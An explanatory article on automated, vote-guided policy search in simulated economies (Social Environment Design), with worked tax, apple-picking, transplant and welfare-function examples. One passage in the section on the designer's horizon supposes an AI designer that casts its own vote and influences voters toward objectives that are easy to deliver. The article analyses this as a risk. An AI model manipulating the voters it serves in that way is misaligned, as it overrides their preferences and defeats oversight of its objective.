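# Automated policy search in simulated economies guided by people's votes and preferences

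## What the method is and the ideas it rests on

Automated policy search uses an AI system to choose economic rules, such as tax rates, by trying many candidate rules on a simulated population. When the search starts with a vote, people first state what they want the rules to achieve, and the system then looks for the rules that come closest in the simulation. Computer scientists and economists have worked on the separate pieces since the early 2000s. In *Position*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) combined these pieces into a repeating procedure they named Social Environment Design. The paper is a proposal that comes with code for a small example economy but reports no experimental results.

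Suppose a town has to set a local income tax and will share the revenue equally among its households. The council asks residents what they want the tax to do. Some want the largest total income for the town, while others care most about the poorest household. A voting rule combines the answers into an objective, the quantity that an AI system called the designer has to maximise. The designer tries one tax rate after another on a simulated copy of the town, whose residents work more or less as the rate changes. The town adopts the rate that scored best, observes its effects for a year, and asks the residents again, since they may now want something else. Each pass through these steps is one voting round. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the voters can be people or AI agents, and each new round starts with the economy as the last one left it.

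In an invented example, the town has three households, which earn 20,000, 40,000 and 120,000 when there is no tax. Each household earns half a percent less for every percentage point of a flat tax, because the tax makes work pay less.

| Flat tax rate | Total income of the town | Income of the poorest household |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 180,000 | 20,000 |
| 25% | 157,500 | 26,250 |
| 50% | 135,000 | 30,000 |
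| 75% | 112,500 | 31,250 |
| 100% | 90,000 | 30,000 |

The designer recommends no tax if the vote favours total income, and a 75% tax if it favours the poorest household. The simulation is identical in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the vote. The table also rests on the guess about how people react to tax. If the council's programmers had assumed that households work the same amount at any tax rate, the designer would have picked a 100% tax and predicted 60,000 for the poorest household. If households then behaved as in the table, the poorest would get only 30,000, less than under the 75% tax.

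### The problem it addresses

It is hard to predict what a new tax will do. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), a paper on training an AI system to set taxes in a simulated economy, reviews the usual methods. Real experiments would be the most convincing, but governments have few chances to run them, and they raise ethical questions because some people have to live under the worse tax. Theory needs no experiment, but its equations can be solved only under strong assumptions. A typical model of optimal taxation covers a single period and needs an assumed figure for how strongly incomes respond to tax rates. Models that follow people over time have given concrete results only for economies of two time steps, and they leave out trade between people. Past data are a poor guide to behaviour under new rules, since people's behaviour depended partly on the rules then in force,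 a problem known as the Lucas critique.

Zheng and colleagues claim that their kind of simulation escapes the Lucas critique, because the participants (the simulated people who live under the rules) work out new strategies whenever the tax changes. This is true of simulated participants, but actual taxpayers might not arrive at the same strategies. The researchers themselves caution against applying their results to any real economy.

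Zhang and colleagues also note that policymakers may put special interests or their own re-election ahead of the public, so giving them a better forecast need not lead to a better tax. The method therefore lets the public set the objective by vote, so the designer has no constituency of its own to please. This is only a partial remedy, because the people who draw up the ballot, build the simulation and decide whether to adopt the result have incentives too.

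### Five borrowed concepts

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works backwards from a desired outcome to the rules that would produce it among self-interested people. A mechanism is a set of rules that determines what each participant receives based on what the participants do. Auctions are the standard example, and Sandholm's *Automated Mechanism Design* adds voting protocols and divorce settlements. Designing these rules is difficult because the designer does not know what people privately want, and people may gain by misstating it.

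Social choice theory deals with the step before that, turning many people's preferences into one decision. Its best-known result on dishonest voting is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Sandholm explains that under any scheme with at least three possible outcomes and no dictator, there are preferences for which somebody does better by reporting untruthfully. In the town, a majority vote between total income and the poorest household gives no one a reason to lie, but adding a third objective to the ballot may give someone a reason. Zhang and colleagues accept that participants may misreport and leave how far a designer could prevent it to later work.

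An agent-based simulation is a computer model of individual participants whose interactions produce an overall outcome. Modellers have traditionally written the rules for participants' behaviour by hand, such as "if the tax exceeds 40%, work one day less". Zheng and colleagues object that such rules are ad hoc and that participants who follow them rarely adapt or act strategically.

Reinforcement learning is an alternative to writing rules by hand. A program takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. (Researchers in the field call a learned way of behaving a "policy", but "strategy" avoids confusion with tax policy.) Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that game theory specifies what a rational outcome would be, while reinforcement learning specifies a procedure by which someone could reach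 one through experience. He also warns that the common shortcut of having a learner treat everyone else as part of its surroundings works only while the others keep their behaviour fixed, and fails when they are all learning at once. In the simulated town, the residents learn simultaneously, and the designer may be learning too.

The leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, from economics connects these ideas. *Revisiting Game-Theoretic Control in Socio-Technical Networks* (2024) defines it as a game in which a leader decides first, anticipating how the followers will respond. Here the designer leads by announcing the tax, and the participants follow by deciding how to respond. To score a tax rate, the designer therefore has to let the participants adapt and score the result, then do the same for the next candidate. This two-level search takes a lot of computation because, as Zhang and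 colleagues point out, every step the designer takes sets off an entire learning process among the participants. *ADAGE* (2025) recasts agent-based modelling in general as a leader in an outer layer and followers in an inner one, and cites Social Environment Design as a case where the outer layer writes new rules.

### Where the idea came from

For about forty years economists designed mechanisms by hand. They guessed at a promising rule and tried to prove that it worked. This produced a small number of rules, each for a particular class of problem. In 2002 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed having a computer design the rules instead. Their program takes the possible outcomes, the probabilities of what each person might want, and an objective, such as the sum of everyone's benefit or the benefit of the worst-off person. It returns the best rule for that one situation. Sandholm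 argued in a 2003 overview that rules designed for one situation can beat general ones and can sometimes get around impossibility theorems, because a rule for one couple's divorce doesn't have to work for every couple.

In Sandholm's divorce example, a couple own a painting, and an arbitrator can give it to the husband, give it to the wife, hang it in a museum under joint ownership, or burn it. Each spouse privately cares for the painting either a little (probability 0.8) or a great deal (0.2). Having it is worth 2 to a spouse who cares a little and 100 to one who cares a great deal. Joint ownership is worth half as much, and burning it is worth -10 to each. If honesty must be each spouse's best course whatever the other reports, the program finds nothing better than always giving the painting to the husband. If honesty only has to be the best course on average, provided the other spouse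 is honest, the program finds a rule that gives the couple joint ownership if both claim to care a little, gives the painting to the spouse who alone claims to care a great deal, and burns it if both do. The risk of burning stops a spouse who cares a little from exaggerating. On Sandholm's figures, this rule raises the couple's expected joint benefit from 21.6 to about 32.5, with a 4% chance that the painting burns.

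Few human arbitrators would have come up with that. It shows both what automated search is good for and what can go wrong with it, because the program takes into account only what somebody wrote into the objective. Sandholm remarks that it did not look for the fairest rule in the first case, because he and Conitzer had not asked for fairness.

The tax-setting procedure is even closer to the one in Vorobeychik, Reeves and Wellman's *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (2012). Their program picks a candidate setting for a rule, estimates how self-interested players would respond, scores the outcome and repeats. They tried it on a two-person auction in which the higher bidder wins a shared good and compensates the loser. When the goal was to narrow the gap in expected benefit between winner and loser, the search went from a rule with a gap of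 2/9 to one with a gap of 1/9, which they had separately proved to be the smallest possible. No such answer is known for a real tax system. They searched over a few numbers rather than whole rulebooks partly because policymakers are much more likely to look for a suitable tax rate than to overhaul the entire tax system.

A tax changes the conditions under which people make their own choices, whereas a mechanism of Sandholm's sort asks people what they want and then sets the outcome. Zhang, Chen and Parkes studied how to choose such changes in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (2009). Chen and Parkes also co-authored Social Environment Design. The 2009 paper considers someone who wants to influence another's behaviour but can only make limited changes to the surroundings, such as a teacher who gives pupils gold stars for checking their answers. The teacher tries a change,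 watches what a pupil does, rules out any possible preferences that the behaviour contradicts, and tries again. Zhang, Chen and Parkes prove that if the list of possible preferences is finite, this process gets within any chosen margin of the best achievable result in a limited number of rounds.

Their basic version assumes an agent who never considers how its behaviour now will affect the incentives it is offered later. This assumption fits taxpayers less well, because a resident who expects high earnings this year to bring a higher tax rate next year may deliberately earn less. The designer would then draw a false conclusion about what she wants.

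### Voting on values, and something else for the means

Zhang and colleagues credit the method's use of voting to the economist Robin Hanson, who has proposed a form of government called futarchy under the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson described democracy as two systems, one for combining what people value and one for combining what they know. He thinks the second works badly and would replace only that one.

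Under Hanson's proposal in *Futarchy*, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, which officials would calculate after the fact, and speculators would bet on which policies will raise it. Each proposal would have two markets, one for welfare if it passes and one for welfare if it fails. Bets in the market whose condition isn't met would be called off. In an example on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, claims on future welfare trade at 125 conditional on a policy passing and at about 65 conditional on it failing. The traders evidently expect the policy to help, so it becomes law.

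Social Environment Design keeps Hanson's vote on values but replaces his betting markets with simulation. A market needs somebody to think of each proposal and traders willing to bet on it, whereas the designer generates its own candidates and can score an enormous number of them. Zheng and colleagues speak of comparing billions of designs. But simulation is less accountable to fact. Traders who misjudge a policy that passes lose money when the welfare figures come in, and Hanson can point to markets that have beaten other forecasters, such as orange juice futures that improved on government weather forecasts. An error in a simulated town remains until somebody compares the town with a real one. Zhang and colleagues list the question of when simulation is useful and when it fails among their open problems.

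Both schemes also assume that values can be cleanly separated from beliefs, which is often not true. A resident may vote for total income because she believes that growth eventually reaches the poor. Her vote then depends on a forecast that neither a market nor a simulation tests.

### Near neighbours

In ordinary policy simulation, people search for policies themselves. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) simulates a graduation ceremony with 12,278 attendees. Each attendee is a language-model agent, meaning a simulated person whose choices come from a prompted language model. Emergency planners move exits, reword announcements or introduce a fire, then compare how the crowd gets out. They think up each option and judge the results themselves. *Cyber-human social co-operating system* (2025) describes a more public version, in which people taking part in a deliberation build the model,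 compare the social, environmental and economic value of policies that people have proposed, and take the promising ones into a consensus discussion.

AI tax design with a fixed objective automates the policy search but doesn't include a vote. Examples are the AI Economist and a tax experiment in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), where the designer sets taxes for four simulated workers on a 25-by-25 grid and the researchers score the designer on equality multiplied by productivity. Multiplying the two is a value judgement, because it means that doubling equality exactly offsets halving productivity. Zhang and colleagues would let the participants make that judgement.

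Some systems hold votes on the means of reaching a goal. In *LLM Economist* (2025), simulated citizens elect a new tax planner every year after seeing each candidate's proposed tax schedule. In the Democratic AI project of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, people voted on the mechanisms. Zhang and colleagues distinguish their framework from such systems because their participants vote only on what the designer should aim for. The difference is small in practice, since a resident who has seen the table of tax rates and votes to favor the poorest household knows she is voting for a 75% tax.

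## One round of the loop, from vote to new policy

The town has one tax rate, three households and a table with five rows, so a resident can tell that a vote for the poorest household is a vote for a 75% tax. Most economies have too many rules and people for such a table. Someone then has to specify what voters report, what the designer may change, and what passes from one year to the next. Zhang and colleagues specify these in a general form and illustrate them with a game about picking apples.

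### The steps of a round

A round starts with the vote. In the town, each resident could report "total" or "poorest" to the voting mechanism, which could be a majority count. The framework leaves the ballot and the counting rule open, but the result has to be a formula that turns everyone's outcomes into one score, because the designer needs a number to maximise. A goal like "be fair to the poorest" therefore has to be written as a quantity, such as the income of the lowest earner.

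The designer then chooses values for the economy's parameters, written φ (phi). For a tax with three brackets, φ is a list of three rates. The designer can't change anything outside φ, so whoever defines φ decides in advance how much the designer can change. If the town's φ contains only a flat rate, the designer can't propose a higher rate for high earners, even if that would help the poorest household most.

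Once φ is fixed, the participants face a complete game, called a partially observable Markov game. It is a game because several participants act at once, each with their own reward. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state of the economy and what the participants do now. "Partially observable" means that each participant sees only part of that state. For example, a household knows its own savings and the tax rate, but not what its neighbours earn. *Large Legislative Models* (2024), which builds on the same kind of game, defines it by the possible states, the actions open to each participant, the rule by which actions move the economy from one state to another, the rewards, and a few other items, such as what each participant can observe.

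The participants now play for their own rewards, not for the objective they voted for, so a household that voted to help the poorest may still work fewer hours when the tax goes up. When play ends, the next vote begins with the economy as it stands.

The *SED Contributor Framework*, a guide for people who want to work on the project, condenses the loop into three steps: define the objective, propose a solution, simulate the outcome. The whole loop can run inside a computer because none of these steps requires a real town to adopt the policy. People still supply information about how their organisations work, how they would respond to various situations, and what they value. According to the guide, newcomers may need less surveying once the models of people are accurate, because a program could estimate their behaviour from existing data. But if the same method were used for voting, a program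 would be casting votes on residents' behalf.

### What the designer maximises

In simplified notation, the designer's problem in round k is:

maximise over φ: E[ Wₖ(u₁, …, uₙ) ]

subject to: distance(φ, φ₀) ≤ ε

and: startₖ = endₖ₋₁

Here u₁ to uₙ are the outcomes of the n participants, and Wₖ is the formula for combining them that was selected by this round's vote. E is the expected value, the average over everything random. φ₀ is the designer's starting economic policy, and ε (epsilon) is the furthest the designer may move from it. The last line sets the opening state of round k to the closing state of the previous round.

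The outcomes depend on φ through the participants' behaviour, which is the hard part of the problem. *Large Legislative Models* represents that behaviour with an "oracle", a black box that takes the rules and returns the strategies the participants settle on. The oracle returns a probability distribution over strategies because the same tax can lead to more than one stable pattern. For example, households might all work long weeks or all work short ones, in each case because their neighbours do. A tax that scores well on average could therefore still turn out badly. No such oracle exists, so the inner half of the two-level search has to stand in for it.

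To see how the limit on change works, suppose the town starts with a 25% tax, votes every year to favor the poorest household, and lets the rate move by at most 20 percentage points per round. The designer raises the tax to 45% in the first year, 65% in the second and 75% in the third. On the earlier assumptions about how people react, the poorest household's income rises from 26,250 to 29,450, then to 31,050 and 31,250. Almost two thirds of the gain comes in the first year, and the council can see how people react to a 45% tax before the rate rises further.

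In this example, each year's tax is the starting point for the next. If φ₀ stayed at the original 25%, the tax could never exceed 45%, however residents voted. *LLM Economist*, in which simulated citizens elect their tax planner, implements this kind of limit. The planner may change each bracket's rate by at most 20 points per tax year, partly to prevent unrealistic jumps and partly to keep the results from swinging too much.

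Rounds are harder to compare because each one starts from the state the previous one left. The designer can test every candidate tax in simulation from the same saved copy of the town, but the town itself goes through each year only once. If households run down their savings under the 45% tax, the 65% tax begins with poorer households, and either rate could be responsible for a disappointing second year.

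### The apple-picking game

In Zhang and colleagues' example, players pick apples, the designer taxes the harvest in brackets, and the revenue goes back to the players in equal shares. Their appendix has seven players and brackets of 1–10, 11–20 and 21 or more apples. To make the steps easier to follow, this section uses an invented version with four players and smaller brackets. It taxes the first five apples at 10%, the next five at 30% and any above ten at 50%.

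| Player | Apples picked | Tax | Equal share of revenue | Apples held at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 10.2 |
| B | 8 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 7.8 |
| C | 4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| D | 0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Player A pays 0.5 on the first five apples, 1.5 on the next five and 1.0 on the last two. The four players together pay 4.8 apples, so each gets back 1.2.

The designer's objective is a weighted mix of the total number of apples and the number the worst-off player has. The weight, η (eta), is the players' average selfishness. At η = 0.5, the two parts count equally. The formula as printed by Zhang and colleagues counts apples picked, so the total is 24, the minimum is 0, and the tax scores 12. If the formula counted apples held after tax, the total would still be 24, but the minimum would be 1.2 and the score 12.6.

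Even this small gap can reverse the designer's choice. Suppose that without a tax, A would pick 13 apples and the others would pick as many as before. The players would then hold exactly what they pick, so both readings give a total of 25, a minimum of 0 and a score of 12.5. A designer that counts apples picked would abolish the tax, because the score with the tax is only 12, while one that counts apples held would keep it, because the score with the tax is 12.6.

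Counting apples picked can also make the vote pointless. As long as D picks nothing under any tax, the minimum stays at zero and the score is just the total multiplied by some weight. Every weight above zero then ranks the possible taxes in the same order, so the vote doesn't affect which one is chosen. Counting apples held restores the effect of the vote. If the total carried 80% of the weight, the tax would score 19.44 against 20 without it, and the designer would abolish it. The printed formula may well be shorthand, since it is hard to see why anyone would redistribute apples and then leave the redistribution out of the score. But a program that followed it literally would account for the tax's effect on effort without counting the apples D receives.

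A tax could do well even on the printed formula if fast picking leaves fewer apples to grow back, because slowing the pickers down can then raise the total. *Social Environment Design (SED)*, the talk on the framework at the 2024 machine-learning conference ICML, presents the game as this kind of problem, a tragedy of the commons, where what benefits each individual hurts the group.

The talk also uses a different ballot. In the paper, the players' selfishness sets the weight, so a fact about how someone behaves counts as a vote on what the tax should achieve. Plenty of people bargain hard at work and still want the tax to help the poor. In the talk, the players vote for a number p, which picks one formula from a family called p-means. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average, and as p falls it gives more weight to those who have least, until only the minimum counts. For the apples held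 at the end, p = 1 gives 6.0, p = 0 gives about 4.6 and p = −1 gives about 3.2, and the result approaches 1.2 as p falls further. For the apples picked, every p at or below zero gives 0, again because of player D.

Zhang and colleagues released the game as code without experimental results, so it shows how the definitions fit together but is not evidence that a designer would find a good tax.

### Whose preferences, and over what period

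The voting mechanism may also count the designer's own preferences. Suppose four players report a selfishness of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which averages 0.5. If the designer adds a report of 1.0, the average becomes 0.6. With 10,000 voters, one more report of equal weight would barely change the average, so the designer's influence depends mostly on how much weight its report gets. A government might have good reason to add a report, for instance to reflect an obligation that a court has imposed on it. The case is weaker for an AI system, because giving it a vote undermines one attraction of the mechanism, which was that the designer would have no constituency of its own to please.

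Players may also misreport their preferences, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If the player at 0.8 wants the highest possible average, reporting 1.0 raises it from 0.5 to 0.55. The designer would then maximise the distorted objective, because it is given no other.

The most consequential of these choices is the designer's horizon. The designer maximises the objective for the current round only. For example, an orchard starts with 40 apples, and whatever the players leave on the trees doubles by the next round, up to a maximum of 40. The players pick four fifths of the apples under a low tax and half under a high tax. If the vote favours the total picked, the designer chooses the low tax, which yields 32 apples in the first round instead of 20. The remaining 8 apples grow to 16. The designer chooses the low tax again in the second round, because it yields about 13 apples instead of 8,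 and in the third round the low tax yields about 5. The players pick about 50 apples over the three rounds, but the high tax would have given them 60 and left a full orchard.

Voters would notice the bare trees, but they could not object through a ballot on how to weigh the total against the minimum. They would need an objective that also counts the apples left at the end of a round. The framework seems to allow such an objective on the ballot, but someone has to think of it in time.

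Other systems score the designer over a longer period. The planner in *LLM Economist* maximises welfare summed over the whole run, which at the standard settings is 3,000 steps, or about 23 tax years. In *ADAGE*, the government maximises households' welfare over their lifetimes. The learned taxes raised welfare because households worked less and consumed more, though they also saved less. A lifetime score includes any welfare lost later because of the lower savings, while a one-round score could reward the extra consumption and miss that loss.

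A short horizon still has advantages. The next vote may replace the objective, so a designer that plans several rounds ahead has to predict what people will want by then. If its score depended on those future objectives, it would also gain from influencing voters to favour whatever is easy to deliver, and it could use its own report in the vote to do so. A one-round designer neglects the orchard, but it has no incentive to change what voters want.

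### What the framework leaves open

The talk lists as an open question what "optimality" could mean when the objective keeps changing. Say the town votes for total income one year and the designer scores 180,000, then the town votes for the poorest household the next year and the designer scores 31,250. The lower score doesn't mean the designer got worse, because the two scores measure different things. One remedy is to divide each score by the best possible score for that round's objective. These ratios can be compared from year to year, but the designer in the orchard would get a perfect ratio in every round while the apples ran out.

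The talk raises two more problems with evaluation: how to tell whether welfare has improved when nobody knows people's true preferences, and what baseline to compare the designer with. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion, since a tax that beats no tax may still do worse than the government's existing schedule or one that an economist could work out quickly. The talk also raises the theoretical questions of when the process converges and how many trials it needs.

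One suggestion in the talk for linking the simulation to real people is to have a large group play the game, then train behaviour clones (models that imitate recorded human choices) on their play. Another question in the talk is which matters a designer should optimise and which it should leave to the market. Solving the optimisation problem can't settle this, because somebody has to decide what φ contains before the designer starts.

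### Objectives, outcomes or mechanisms

Instead of having people vote on an objective, a system can show them concrete results and work out the objective from their choices. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) did this for the rules that allocate donor hearts in the United States, in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They object to the common practice of asking people which of two patients should get an organ, because that question is about the means rather than what the whole system should achieve.

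Their 26 respondents compared pairs of imaginary transplant systems, each described by six figures, including years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and the transplant rate for disadvantaged patients. In one pair, the second system gained 0.7 more years of life per donor and had better survival on the waiting list, but it gave transplants to 57.2% of socio-economically disadvantaged patients, compared with 62.6% in the first. After each answer, a program ruled out the weightings of the six figures that the answer contradicted and chose the next pair. It needed about 40 answers per person, ranging from 17 to 74. The researchers then averaged everyone's weights, which came to 0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for waiting-list survival and only 0.04 for the distance hearts travel, and trained an allocation rule to maximise the resulting score.

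In a simulation based on transplant records from April to December 2019, the new rule reached 95% of the score of an allocation with perfect foresight, while the existing rule reached 66%. But a simple rule that always gives the heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years reached 92%, so most of the improvement didn't require asking anyone about trade-offs. The elicited weights mainly raised the transplant rate for disadvantaged patients. Among the socio-economically disadvantaged, the rate was 66.2%, against 60.8% under the simple rule. The respondents came from academic communities, and the study dropped people who quit before the end.

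Each person's weights correctly predicted about three quarters of their answers to ten further questions. Among the 13 people who had explained their choices in writing, the weights got 82.3% right, while language models that also read the explanations got at most 79.2%. But fixed weights imply fixed rates of exchange, so a respondent who thinks that no gain in years of life could justify letting the rate for disadvantaged patients fall below 50% can't express that in six weights.

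The third possibility is to let people choose the rules themselves. The table compares the three, using the town's tax as the example.

| What people judge | A question for the town | What is left to the designer | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Should the tax raise total income or the income of the poorest household? | Finding the tax | Zhang and colleagues |
| Outcomes | Would you rather have a total of 157,500 with 26,250 for the poorest, or 135,000 with 30,000? | Inferring the objective from the answers, then finding the tax | Zilberstein and colleagues |
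| Whole mechanisms | Would you rather have a 25% tax or a 50% tax? | Proposing the options | *LLM Economist*; Google DeepMind's Democratic AI |

People have to take less on trust as you move down the table. Someone who votes for an objective relies on the designer both to find a good tax and to predict its effects. Someone who votes for a 50% tax knows what she will get, at least on paper, but she has to predict the effects herself unless she has already lived under such a tax. If she is asked to choose between outcomes instead, she doesn't have to predict them, but she can't see the policy that would produce them, so a resident who thinks it wrong to take half of anyone's income can't say so by choosing between two income figures.

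Votes on mechanisms also make it easier for a majority to serve itself. In one run of *LLM Economist* with three simulated workers, two of them kept electing each other as tax planner, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. A vote between the total and the minimum would have made it harder for those two to favor themselves, because neither formula changes when two people trade places, so neither can be used to single out the third worker. Such a vote still wouldn't be neutral, because the household in the town that earns 120,000 does best with no tax and can get that result by voting for total income.

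## Asking people what policy should achieve and combining their answers

A resident who votes to put the poorest household ahead of total income has not told the council how much total income she would give up to help that household. She might welcome the 25% tax but think the 50% tax goes too far. To find out, someone has to ask her more questions and turn her answers into a utility function, a formula that scores any outcome by how much she likes it. The council then has to combine the utility functions of all the residents, and several reasonable methods lead to different taxes.

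### From answers to a utility function

The council could ask residents to rate each outcome from 0 to 10. Ratings are already numbers, but one resident's 7 may be another's 9, and many people find it hard to put a number on an outcome. Rankings don't require numbers, but they don't show whether someone's second choice is nearly as good as their first or far worse. It is easiest for residents to say which of two outcomes they prefer. Each of these pairwise comparisons reveals very little, so the choice of pairs matters a lot.

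Whether the question mentions amounts also matters. Zilberstein and colleagues describe how the US transplant network set the weights in its newest lung-allocation rules. The network asked the public which of two attributes, such as blood type and distance, should count for more if all else is equal. That is hard to answer without knowing how many miles are involved.

A comparison between two concrete outcomes does include the amounts. Suppose a resident's utility is the town's total income plus r times the income of the poorest household, and the council wants to learn r. It first asks whether she prefers the results of no tax or of a 25% tax. The tax lowers total income by 22,500 and raises the poorest household's income by 6,250, so if she prefers the tax, r is at least 22,500 / 6,250 = 3.6. Going from 25% to 50% lowers total income by another 22,500 but raises the poorest household's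 income by only 3,750, so if she rejects the increase, r is at most 6. A good third question is whether she would give up 24,000 of total income to raise the poorest household's income by 5,000, because her answer shows whether r is above or below 4.8, the middle of the remaining range. The council can ask this even though no tax rate in the town has exactly that effect, because the question is only meant to measure r.

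### How the heart-transplant study chose its questions

Zilberstein and colleagues had six weights to find instead of one, because they assumed that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the six figures describing each imaginary transplant system:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

The program first rescales each figure to run from 0 to 1, reversing distance so that a higher number is always better. Each answer rules out every weighting on one side of a plane through the space of possible weights. The program picks the next pair so that the new plane passes through the middle of the remaining region, just as the third question in the town split the range between 3.6 and 6.

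This cutting phase is fast at first, but it can stall before the region gets small, and nobody has proved a limit on how many questions it needs. So after 30 questions the program switches to a second method, called sieving, which has a proven limit. Sieving works with a list of millions of imaginary systems, scaled so that the squares of each system's six figures add up to 1. This scaling means that a person's favourite is the system whose figures are in the same proportions as her weights, so finding the favourite also finds the weights. In each round, she compares pairs until the program can sort a small random sample from the list. From the sorted sample, the program works out which other systems cannot be her favourite and removes them. Each round removes at least half the list on average, and the answers from the first phase have already removed many systems before sieving starts.

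The researchers tested the methods on simulated respondents before recruiting people. Random questions did not determine the weights within 250 comparisons. Sieving alone took more than 100 comparisons for high precision, cutting alone took up to about 50, and the combination took fewer than either. One rival method was about as quick, but the combination had 30% less error when the simulated respondents answered close comparisons unreliably. Real respondents then needed about 40 comparisons each, about as many as the simulation had predicted. Those who gave up did so after about eight.

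Forty questions are enough only because the method assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the figures. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if utility is assumed only to rise with each figure, finding the best outcome for just two people can take an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of figures. To allow the hard floors that fixed weights exclude, the researchers would therefore have to replace the weighted sum with another assumption that still keeps the number of questions small.

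On the ten test questions, the learned weights were right about three quarters of the time. Their accuracy rises to 80.0% if the questions that respondents called too close to call are excluded, and to 93.6% if a wrong prediction also counts as right when the two systems' scores differ by no more than 0.1. Most of the errors were therefore on near-ties. But 0.1 is a wide margin in this study, where the simulated scores were 0.441 for the allocation rule trained on the averaged weights, 0.430 for the simple rule of maximising years gained, and 0.308 for current US practice. The best allocation possible in hindsight scored 0.466, which gives the figures of 95% and 66%. If these scores are on the same scale as the margin, the weights are precise enough to show that current practice falls short of what respondents wanted. It is less clear that they can separate the trained rule from the simple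 one, although averaging over 26 people removes some of the individual error.

To train the rule, the researchers computed the best allocation for January to March 2019, knowing which donors and patients would appear. They then trained a neural network to imitate those decisions without that knowledge, and tested it on the rest of the year. Recipients gained 10.1 years of life per donor, compared with 4.5 under current practice. Hearts travelled 731 miles on average instead of 610, but respondents had said that distance mattered very little.

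Respondents also disagreed in ways the averages don't show. One of the six figures, the transplant rate for patients whose blood type or antibodies make a match hard to find, had an average weight of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few respondents must have cared about these patients far more than the rest did. Averaging everyone's weights and maximising the result is the same as maximising the sum of everyone's utilities, and that sum is the same whether a given total loss falls on a few people or is spread across everyone. Zilberstein and colleagues had enough answers from each person to use a different formula, and they acknowledge that the average is only one option.

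### What one question per person cannot show

Few governments could ask every citizen 40 questions. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) study how much a council can learn from a very large population if each person answers only one or two. They too assume that utilities are weighted sums.

One comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average utility. If the council picks its questions at random from all directions, people will, on average, choose options that favour what they care about. The council can therefore learn the average of everyone's weights from the pooled answers. When utility is a weighted sum, the option that scores best on the average weights also has the highest average utility.

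A more egalitarian objective depends on how widely people's utilities are spread, and one answer per person can't show that. In an invented town called Ashford, half the residents want higher taxes, half want lower taxes, and hardly anyone minds whether the new library goes in the east or the west. In another, Burley, the library's location divides the town and hardly anyone minds about taxes. Each council asks every resident one question, such as whether she prefers higher taxes with an eastern library or lower taxes with a western one. Both towns split evenly on that question, and on every other one too if the residents who hardly mind are equally likely to lean either way. Yet a council that doesn't want to leave half its residents miserable should leave taxes alone in Ashford but can change them freely in Burley.

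We can tell the two towns apart by also asking the same people whether they prefer higher taxes with a western library or lower taxes with an eastern one. In Ashford, everyone who chose higher taxes the first time does so again. In Burley, people who chose higher taxes the first time did so to get the eastern library, so now they choose lower taxes. The totals are still even in both towns, but the pairs of answers are completely different.

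Ge and colleagues prove this in general for an objective equal to average utility minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The two towns show that the same problem arises for an objective based only on the worst-off person. Ge and colleagues also prove that two comparisons per person reveal the whole distribution of people's weights, although estimating it well takes more people. A single question about how strongly people feel can do the same. If the councils ask who *strongly* prefers higher taxes, half of Ashford says yes and almost nobody in Burley does.

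These results assume that the council can construct a question about any trade-off. They also assume that everyone cares equally strongly overall and that people differ only in what they care about. A council that wants to favour those with the most at stake would have to find out who they are in some other way.

When money for surveys is short, a council also has to decide whom to ask. An AI model could guess the missing answers, but it will guess better for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) define each person's utility as how accurately the data represent them, and collect real answers where they raise overall welfare most. They prove that maximising average accuracy can leave one group badly represented even when the budget could cover every group's needs. In their training experiments, real answers to 20% of the questions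 closed 75–86% of the gap between using only the model's guesses and using only real answers. But the "real" answers came from a dataset of synthetic personas, so the figure may not hold for real people.

### The sum, the product and the minimum

With everyone's utilities in hand, the council still needs a social welfare function to combine them. Zhang and colleagues give three examples that could go on the ballot:

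Utilitarian: W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

Nash: W = (u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ)^(1/n)

Egalitarian: W = min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

The Nash function ranks policies exactly as the plain product does, since taking the nth root doesn't change the order. Suppose a town has three equally large groups and three possible policies, with these utilities:

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
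| A | 12 | 6 | 2 | **20** | 144 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 4 | 18 | **196** | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | **5** |

A has the highest sum because group 1's gain outweighs everyone else's loss. C has the highest minimum, although moving from B to C lowers the utility of groups 1 and 2 by two points each and raises group 3's by only one. The product depends on proportional changes. Moving from A to B cuts group 1's utility by 42%, raises group 2's by 17% and doubles group 3's, so the product goes up.

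The groups could also vote between two policies at a time instead of using a formula. B beats A by two groups to one, because groups 2 and 3 prefer it, and B beats C because groups 1 and 2 prefer it. The majority therefore picks B, as the product does, but this is a coincidence, because majority voting ignores how much anyone gains or loses. If group 1 got 1,000 from policy A, the sum and the product would both pick A, but B would still win the vote.

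A vote on the objectives gives the same result if the groups can foresee which policy each objective leads to. Group 1 votes for the sum because it wants A, group 3 votes for the minimum because it wants C, and the product wins. The result might differ if people voted on principle, without knowing which group they belonged to.

### Majorities that go in circles

Majority voting doesn't always produce a winner. Changing a few of the numbers is enough to show this:

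| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 3 | 4 | Sum (21) |
| B | 8 | 8 | 3 | Product (192) |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | Minimum (5) |

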